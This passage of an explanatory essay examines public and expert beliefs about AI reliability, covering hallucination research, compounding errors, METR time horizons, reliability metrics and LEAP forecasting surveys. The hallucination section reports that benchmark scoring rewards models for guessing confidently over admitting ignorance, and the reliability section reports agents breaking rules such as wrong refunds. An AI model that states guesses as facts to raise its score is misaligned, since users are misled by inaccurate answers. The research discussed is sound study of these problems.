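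The broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers, and news is a hard subject for a system trained mostly on data that is months old. An answer can also have a significant problem without being false. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's free default model at least three times since the audit, so the figure may no longer hold. But popular products gave many flawed answers to ordinary questions, which counts against the idea that only people with outdated or unlucky experiences find AI unreliable.

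The audit also found errors quite unlike the famous ones, including slightly wrong quotations and links to the wrong article. People rarely share screenshots of these, so public discussion probably makes AI seem more absurd than it is, but also more accurate than it is on subjects such as the news.

### Whether exposure explains low expectations

Lack of exposure may explain part of people's low expectations of AI, since in some polls those who use it heavily or know more about it expect more of it. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were more than twice as likely as non-users to expect AI to benefit medical research. Americans who told Quinnipiac they knew hardly anything about AI were the most likely to distrust its information.

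People who expect a lot of AI have more reason to use it and read about it, so neither result shows that exposure raises expectations. Age and education could also affect both exposure and expectations. Even among Annenberg's heavy users, about half expected AI to make online information less accurate.

The experts in Pew's survey expected more than the public did of AI's effect on productivity, but less of its ability to think on its own. Knowing more about AI seems to raise some expectations of it and lower others.

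Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who understand less about what AI is and how it works are generally more receptive to using it. They attribute this to AI seeming more magical to these people. A poem by a machine is more astonishing to someone who has no idea how a machine could write one, and an explanation of the method makes it seem more ordinary.

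This finding is compatible with the exposure explanation, because receptivity is a willingness to use AI, and the researchers found that a higher opinion of AI's capability did not explain the link. People can be enchanted by a chatbot they think is rather limited or, like the resisters, understand how powerful AI is and want nothing to do with it. The study does, however, undermine the common assumption that sceptics are mainly people who don't understand the technology.

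The release of GPT-5 was a rough natural test of whether exposure to better systems changes people's judgement, because it gave many free users their first regular access to reasoning. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes reactions on social media as muted, with confusion and anger over the removal of older models that people had become attached to. The people who complained may have been unusually devoted users, and only 7% of free users were using reasoning on a given day, so the episode doesn't show that exposure has no effect. A proper test would give a random selection of free users several months with the best agents and compare their forecasts with those of people who kept the free version.

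### Dislike of the companies

People who dislike AI companies may also underrate their products, as they might a boastful salesman's. Nearly half of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. But if a poll found low trust and low estimates of AI's ability in the same people, it would not show which caused which. Bad results from a chatbot may lead someone to distrust the company for exaggerating.

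In polls, Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but their trust in its information is not clearly lower. This suggests that hostility toward AI companies doesn't lower people's estimates of AI's accuracy by much, if at all. The evidence is indirect, because concern about AI is not the same as dislike of the companies.

The experiments with AI labels on artworks come closer to showing cause and effect, but they measured reactions to AI in general, and only to creative work. Researchers could test whether disliking a company lowers people's estimates of its system's ability. They could show people identical answers to factual questions under the names of companies they like and dislike, then ask how well each system would answer the next question.

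## The technical case that AI will stay unreliable

Some people who expect AI to stay unreliable know the technology well, and one helped invent the methods behind it. Their reasons concern how language models work, so a better chatbot wouldn't necessarily change their minds. Some of them think language models can never reach human-level intelligence. Others leave that open, but expect businesses to adopt AI slowly because it isn't reliable enough to work unsupervised.

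Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that making them larger would not be enough. He proposed machines that learn how the world behaves, for example from video, and use this to predict the results of their actions. He has also argued in talks that if every word a model writes has some chance of taking its answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

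The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains the unreliability differently. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, do badly on cases unlike their training examples. He also thinks chatbots make things up because they have learned how people write but keep no separate record of facts. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with older methods that use explicit symbols and rules. Neither he nor LeCun thinks intelligent machines are impossible.

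In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their argument doesn't depend on a technical ceiling. If they are right, companies might spend years working out when to rely on an AI system even if it does very well on benchmarks.

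### Why language models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucinations to both pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and post-training, when engineers adjust it to give better answers. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

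Pretraining leads to errors like this because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur throughout its training text, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If the birthday appears in the text once or never, the model has little evidence of the date. It has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date.

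Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. They prove that, roughly,

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges.

A model that would misjudge 10% of the statements will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes. The exact formula subtracts two corrections from that 20%. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining.

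An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), gives a rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

The result covers only models that still match their training text closely, though the title makes hallucination sound inevitable. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance when it has no good answer, but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how researchers grade models.

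Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements. A company that wants to top the rankings has a reason to prefer the version that guesses.

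Kalai and colleagues would rather change how the main benchmarks score answers than add more tests for hallucinations. If a wrong answer lost three points, for instance, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess had a better than 75% chance of being right. The honest model in the example would still score 60, while the guessing model would drop to −44.

This explanation supports the pessimists only in part. On this account, models guess overconfidently because of choices that companies can change, although changing them would probably have a drawback, since a model that admits ignorance more often also answers fewer questions. But better grading wouldn't fix every error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the question contained all the information it needed.

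### What the remedies have achieved

Hallucinations have become less common, at least in OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's free models. The company reported two reductions in 2026, but multiplying them to get one bigger reduction would be wrong, because the May figure is for false claims and the later one is for answers with at least one error.

Some independent evidence suggests that models' stated confidence has become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent models, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are correct closer to 80% of the time. Claude models did particularly well.

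Good calibration isn't enough to identify wrong answers, however. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated but gives its user no idea which ones to check. To be useful for this, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. Recent models improved on one, but on the other they made no noticeable progress, and some of the newest did worse than older ones.

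Web search is another remedy, and an obvious one for facts like birthdays. But it replaces some invented facts with sourcing errors, which were the most common serious problem in the European broadcasters' audit of news answers. By late 2026, the remedies had made hallucinations rarer, but users still couldn't easily spot the rest.

### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). LeCun's argument about long answers applies the same calculation to words.

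The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of error regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the job. Human work would look hopeless under those assumptions too. A programmer makes dozens of mistakes a day and corrects most of them before anyone else sees the code.

Checking and retrying can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches nine out of ten mistakes, and retries those steps once with the same 99% chance of success. About 0.11% of steps then go wrong, so the agent completes all 100 steps about 90% of the time. If it catches only half of its mistakes, it completes them all about 60% of the time.

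Retrying helps only if the next attempt has a real chance of going differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the bare car wash question all twenty times, so asking it again was unlikely to help. The agent also needs a way to check its attempts, and it has no automatic test of whether it has understood what a customer wants.

Mistakes may also cluster in certain jobs. If an agent makes no mistakes in half of its jobs and has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step in the rest, its average error rate is 1% per step. It would complete about 57% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if every step in every job had a 1% chance of a mistake.

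Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that language models' accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over a long task, and noted that models may correct their own mistakes. They also point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Even if every mistake is fatal, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. That tenfold difference would be hard to notice by testing both models on a single step.

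### The gap between 50% and 80%

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 50% horizon would be its half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

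Ord's model predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time will be about 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) as those it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured task lengths of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the measurements were.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results on its original set of tasks as 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have predicted about 93 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks than Ord's model predicts and completed more of the very long ones. In the formula for success rates, b was about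 0.6 for Opus 4.5 and about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Agents might become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, for example because most failures come from misunderstanding it at the start. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord that something like this was happening, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton had added a second number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate stays constant during a task and lower if it falls. He found that k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

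With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. Ord had expected the model to have an unusually low k, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He suspected there was too little data on any single model.

Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty, which could produce the same results even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task. Zhao (2026) proves in the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a collection of tasks with constant but different failure rates can generate the kind of curve that Hamilton and Ord took as evidence of a falling rate. Opus 4.5 would then have failed some short tasks because they were hard.

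Repeated attempts at the same task can help decide between these explanations. If an agent has an even chance on every task of a given length, it will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, it will succeed twice in a row on half of them. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Independent attempts would have produced about 60%. Success on these tasks therefore depends more on the particular task, and less on luck, than the horizon alone suggests.

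Zhao's own analysis found no evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had estimated the time humans take to complete the tasks. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty, which the data can't confirm.

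The 80% horizon is hard to measure. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A small change in a model's success rate could therefore move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is within that range.

The choice of statistical method matters even more. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because they didn't properly account for unusually hard tasks. Someone from METR's side disagreed in the comments and compared estimates for what was probably Opus 4.5. METR's own estimate on its revised tasks was 42 minutes, while Moss's method gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for one picked at random. A statistician who works with METR had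 done a similar calculation for recent models and got horizons about twice as long as METR's.

Much commercial work needs a success rate nearer 99%, and estimates of what AI can do at that level are even more uncertain. According to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task AI can complete 99% of the time.

### What METR's tasks leave out

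Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's chart. That is almost six times the 42 minutes for the earlier model that was probably Opus 4.5. A horizon this long makes it hard to defend the idea that AI is reliable only for trivial jobs, at least in software.

METR has warned against reading too much into such numbers. Its revised collection, which METR (2026) described in January, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, so few are hard enough to test the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

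The kind of task makes an even bigger difference. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating a computer. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 2 to 6 minutes on that work. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans.

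The figures are also much lower for real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer. An expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, so a 4-hour task on METR's scale could take a specialist at OpenAI 24 minutes. Naam accepts this but says it isn't enough to explain the gap for the newest models, whose horizons he estimates from their scores on a general index of ability.

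### Measuring reliability separately from capability

Time horizons combine what an agent can do with how consistently it does it. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tried to measure reliability separately. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where an average success rate is not enough to show that a system is safe. They defined twelve measures in four groups.

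| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much of its normal success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
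| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

They calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have a good average.

The 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers ran each task five times and also tested the agents with reworded instructions and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

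Over those two years, reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The agents generally handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which sounds especially discouraging but may be partly due to the formula for consistency of outcomes. A weak model that never solves a task gets a perfect score on it, while one that solves it 90% of the time scores only 0.64. So a model that is just beginning to solve hard tasks will look less consistent than one that always fails them. This variation is a problem for anyone who depends on the agent, but it can be a sign of progress.

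The study is also fairly narrow, using two benchmarks and one set of supporting software for each. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When the researchers left those out, nearly all the agents scored better on predictability and safety, so some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from faults in the test.

### Whether reliability will catch up

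On METR's tasks, reliability has risen together with capability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI models can complete 50% of the time doubled every 207 days, and the length they can complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days. They also read through failed attempts and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 model at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

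If the horizons keep growing at the same rate, low reliability on a given task is temporary. Assuming Ord's constant failure rate, the table shows how long agents would take to go from 50% success on tasks of a given length to higher success rates on tasks of the same length.

| Success rate needed | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
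|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

The real delays may well be longer than the table suggests. For Opus 4.5, closing the measured gap between 50% and 80% would take 14 to 24 months, about twice the table's figure. Progress may also be slower outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

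The gains of 2026 count heavily against the simple version of the compounding argument. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 words during a long task, and each word has the same chance of ruining the result. To succeed half the time, the agent would have to keep that chance below one in 14,000. Either models have become that accurate or, more plausibly, they correct many of their mistakes.

The same gains don't refute LeCun's main claim, because METR's software tasks have clear goals and don't involve the physical world. A model could do all of them and still lack the understanding of the world that he considers essential. Marcus can argue that agents succeed partly because ordinary software runs and tests their code, which resembles the combination of methods he recommends. But this also means that products built around language models could become reliable even if he is right about the models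 themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to test with benchmarks because it concerns what organisations will do. In a paper with Rabanser, they observe that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but it is too unreliable to handle refunds unsupervised.

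If checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it, and a person has to redo one piece in ten, an AI assistant saves about 70% of the person's time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, even one that is right 99% of the time saves nothing until people are willing to stop checking.

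## How public forecasts of AI capability compare with experts'

Few people follow the technical arguments about language models, but researchers can still ask the public what AI will be able to do by a given year and compare the answers with experts'. The American public expects less progress than experts do on most specific questions, but it has often expected at least as much on vaguer ones, such as when machines will reach human-level intelligence.

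### The panel

Much of the evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three waves, which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

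Each wave has five or six questions. Participants see background information, past figures where they exist, and written rules for judging the outcome. They can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they expect rather than what they hope or fear. Not everyone answers every wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second wave.

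The public sample is unusual because most of its members had already taken part in demanding research projects for the institute through an online platform. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party. But weighting can't correct for a willingness to spend half an hour on AI forecasts for $8, and people willing to do that may know more about AI than the general public.

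The expert sample overrepresented people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI. They made up 14% of those the researchers had set out to survey but 28% of those who answered. Employees of the top AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents instead of 18%. Correcting for both imbalances made little difference to the results.

Careless answers probably don't explain the gap between the public's and experts' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

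### Where the public expects less

In the first three waves, the public's median forecast showed less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In the other 9%, the difference was too small to rule out chance. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The table gives some examples.

| Forecast for 2030 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath (median) | 75% | 50% |
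| Share of the group expecting a FrontierMath score of at least 90% | 23% | 6% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI (median) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles (median) | 20% | 12% |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The institute counts a score of 90% as saturation, meaning the test is too easy to show further progress. The 23% in the table is the share of experts whose own middle estimate was at least 90%, not the probability of saturation.

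Only the FrontierMath questions are directly about ability. The share of rides in driverless cars also depends on regulators, manufacturers and passengers, so someone who expects it to stay low may still think the cars will drive very well.

The public's forecasts are low only compared with the experts'. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so a rise to 12% would be more than fortyfold. For work hours, participants saw a starting figure of 2%, and the median member of the public expected five times that by 2030. A later version of the source raised the starting figure to about 4%. People who thought AI had reached its limits would probably not have given these answers.

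The starting figures also weaken one explanation for the gap, that people who have used only free chatbots may not know how good the best systems are. Everyone who answered the question about work hours saw the same estimate of current use, and the public still expected less growth from there than experts did.

Experts' forecasts overlap a great deal with the public's. Murphy and colleagues report that, across the questions that clearly concern AI's progress, a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This means the expert expects faster progress about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. On work hours, a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less, which is below the public's typical forecast.

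The gap between the public's and experts' forecasts may be widening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which repeated a first-wave question about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

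### Disagreement among experts

Experts also disagree with one another, which comparing medians can hide. One LEAP question was whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when the survey began. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. A quarter also expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10% of it.

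Experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

Experts' professions explain very little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies gave similar forecasts on nearly every question. This counts against the suspicion that people in the industry predict fast progress because their salaries depend on it.

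The leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the median expert does. Murphy and colleagues summarise these leaders' public statements as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In August 2025 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in perhaps five to ten years.

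These leaders see systems that the public hasn't seen yet, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they also raise enormous sums from investors who need to believe them. They rarely define their terms as precisely as survey researchers do, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree with the experts.

In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

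LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times what a human would cost. A system that outperformed nearly every programmer, lawyer and scientist would still not qualify if it were only an average therapist. The company leaders' dates therefore differ from 2050 partly because they are forecasts of something different.

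People who doubt that AGI will arrive before 2050 share that view with many experts. But the same experts expect large advances long before then, so their late dates for AGI give little reason to think AI will stay much as it is.

### The scenario question

One of LEAP's most quoted results does not mean what the institute first reported. Participants in the first wave read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

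The question was actually what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and a pseudonymous user called titotal then explained there why the answer to that question is not a probability.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, not 20%. Someone who trusts the panel's judgement much less could give the same answer while believing in a very different chance of rapid progress.

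Nobody can infer the experts' beliefs from the published figures, because nobody knows how many experts understood the question. The descriptions ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute corrected the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, defended the design, arguing that researchers can check a forecast about the panel's answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. titotal accepted that some questions need to be checkable, but recommended also asking people directly what they believe. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions, and he did not think it invalidated the rest of the report.

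A commenter on the post separately objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People told that this is slow progress may raise their expectations, and anyone who expects less has no scenario to choose.

### The eight-hour question

The widest gap between public and expert forecasts on a question about ability comes from the eighth wave. Participants forecast when an AI model would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark was 1.5 hours. Participants also forecast how long that horizon would be by the end of the year.

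| Group (median forecasts) | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 11 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 21 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 4.6 years |

The doubling times in the last column are calculated from the forecasts, not reported in the survey. Growing from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings (log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4). If each date refers to the middle of the year, the superforecasters expected this growth to take about 26 months, the experts about 50 and the public about 134. Dividing those periods by 2.4 gives the doubling times.

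All three groups therefore expected growth to slow. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was about seven months, which would have put the eight-hour mark in autumn 2027. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated about four months, which would bring it forward to early 2027. The public's implied doubling time is about 14 times as long as the four-month estimate.

The short-term forecasts are surprisingly close. The median member of the public expected the horizon to double to three hours by the end of the year, almost the same as the experts. The public's median forecasts implied that going from three hours to eight would take another ten and a half years. These medians come from separate questions, so there may be no single person who holds both views. But the public evidently expected progress to become slow, and did not think it was slow already.

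Some participants may have taken the question to be about replacing an experienced employee, and so reasonably given a later date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading.

### Exponential growth bias

One possible reason for low forecasts is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people exponential growth as a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to continue the pattern by intuition. The answers were generally far too low.

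In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same tendency in people's finances. People who treat an exponential curve as if it were closer to a straight line underestimate how quickly savings grow and how much a loan costs. In their data, households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

The bias could produce large errors in forecasts of AI over long periods. If a horizon of 1.5 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 12 hours after one year and 96 hours after two. Someone who sees it gain 1.5 hours in the first four months, and assumes it will keep gaining the same amount every four months, would expect 6 hours after one year and 10.5 after two.

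However, the bias is a poor explanation for the public's answer of 2037 to the eight-hour question, because eight hours was only 2.4 doublings away. Adding 1.5 hours every four months would reach it in about 17 months, compared with 10 months for exponential growth. The public's own forecast for the end of 2026 implied slower growth, with a gain of 1.5 hours in a little over eight months, but even that pace would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029.

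The typical member of the public thus expected slower than linear progress. So did the typical expert. If gains continued at the pace implied by that expert's forecast for 2026, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2028, but the experts' median date was 2030. The superforecasters' date is roughly consistent with linear progress. These forecasts seem to reflect a belief that progress will run into obstacles more than a failure to appreciate compound growth.

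Expecting AI progress to slow may be reasonable, because no exponential growth continues forever, and it depends on investment and electricity supplies that can't keep multiplying at the same rate. People who expected a slowdown could be wrong about its timing even if their arithmetic was correct.

Exponential growth bias may affect forecasts about AI, but this is still conjecture. LEAP's medians aren't enough to tell, because a low forecast could come from underestimating exponential growth or from expecting growth to slow. Researchers could test how well people extrapolate ordinary series of numbers, then see whether those with the strongest bias also forecast the slowest progress in AI. They could also show half of the participants what a constant doubling time would lead to and see how many change their forecasts.

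### The scale of minds

Another possible reason is that people overestimate the distance between a foolish mind and a brilliant one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom repeated it in *Superintelligence* (2014). When people imagine a scale of intelligence, they tend to put the village idiot near one end and Albert Einstein near the other. Yudkowsky and Bostrom consider this scale too narrow. On one that also includes mice, chimpanzees, and possible minds far beyond ours, the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place.

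Their reason is that all humans have brains of nearly the same size and design. Most people who struggle at school can still learn some algebra, which a chimpanzee can't do however long it studies. If only small variations in one design separate a dull person from a genius, engineers who build the equivalent of a dull person may need only a little more work to build the equivalent of a genius. Bostrom thought that reaching the level of the village idiot would almost certainly be harder than going from there to far beyond Einstein.

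If they are right, an AI would seem hopeless for years and then its change from foolish to brilliant would feel very sudden, so it is a mistake to infer from a foolish AI that a brilliant one is generations away. People think of the difference between foolish and brilliant as enormous because it matters so much in human life and because they rarely need to compare themselves with anything but other people.

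The argument has several weak points. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that applies to mice, people and machines, so the distances in the picture are only illustrative. Biological similarity is also a poor guide to engineering difficulty. Two brains may differ only slightly in design, yet programmers may need decades to bridge the difference in what they can do.

In 1967, a chess program called Mac Hack beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a weak amateur player. Computers didn't beat the world champion in a match until Deep Blue's victory thirty years later, by which time they had become vastly more powerful. The range of human skill in chess was therefore quite wide for machines.

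A single scale also suits current AI systems badly because their abilities are so uneven. A model that solves research-level mathematics problems but advises people to walk to the car wash when they want their car washed is at neither the village idiot's position nor Einstein's. It may never pass through either, and may instead become superhuman at one task after another while remaining foolish at some. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI will take a long time to go from foolish to brilliant, but it is weak evidence that the change will be quick.

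This explanation of the public's forecasts is as speculative as exponential growth bias, but it fits with the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people estimated how hard tasks would be for ChatGPT from how hard they are for humans. Someone who also judges AI's rate of progress by human standards might expect a machine to take many years to get from a beginner's level to an expert's, as a person usually does.

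### Surveys in which the public expects fast progress

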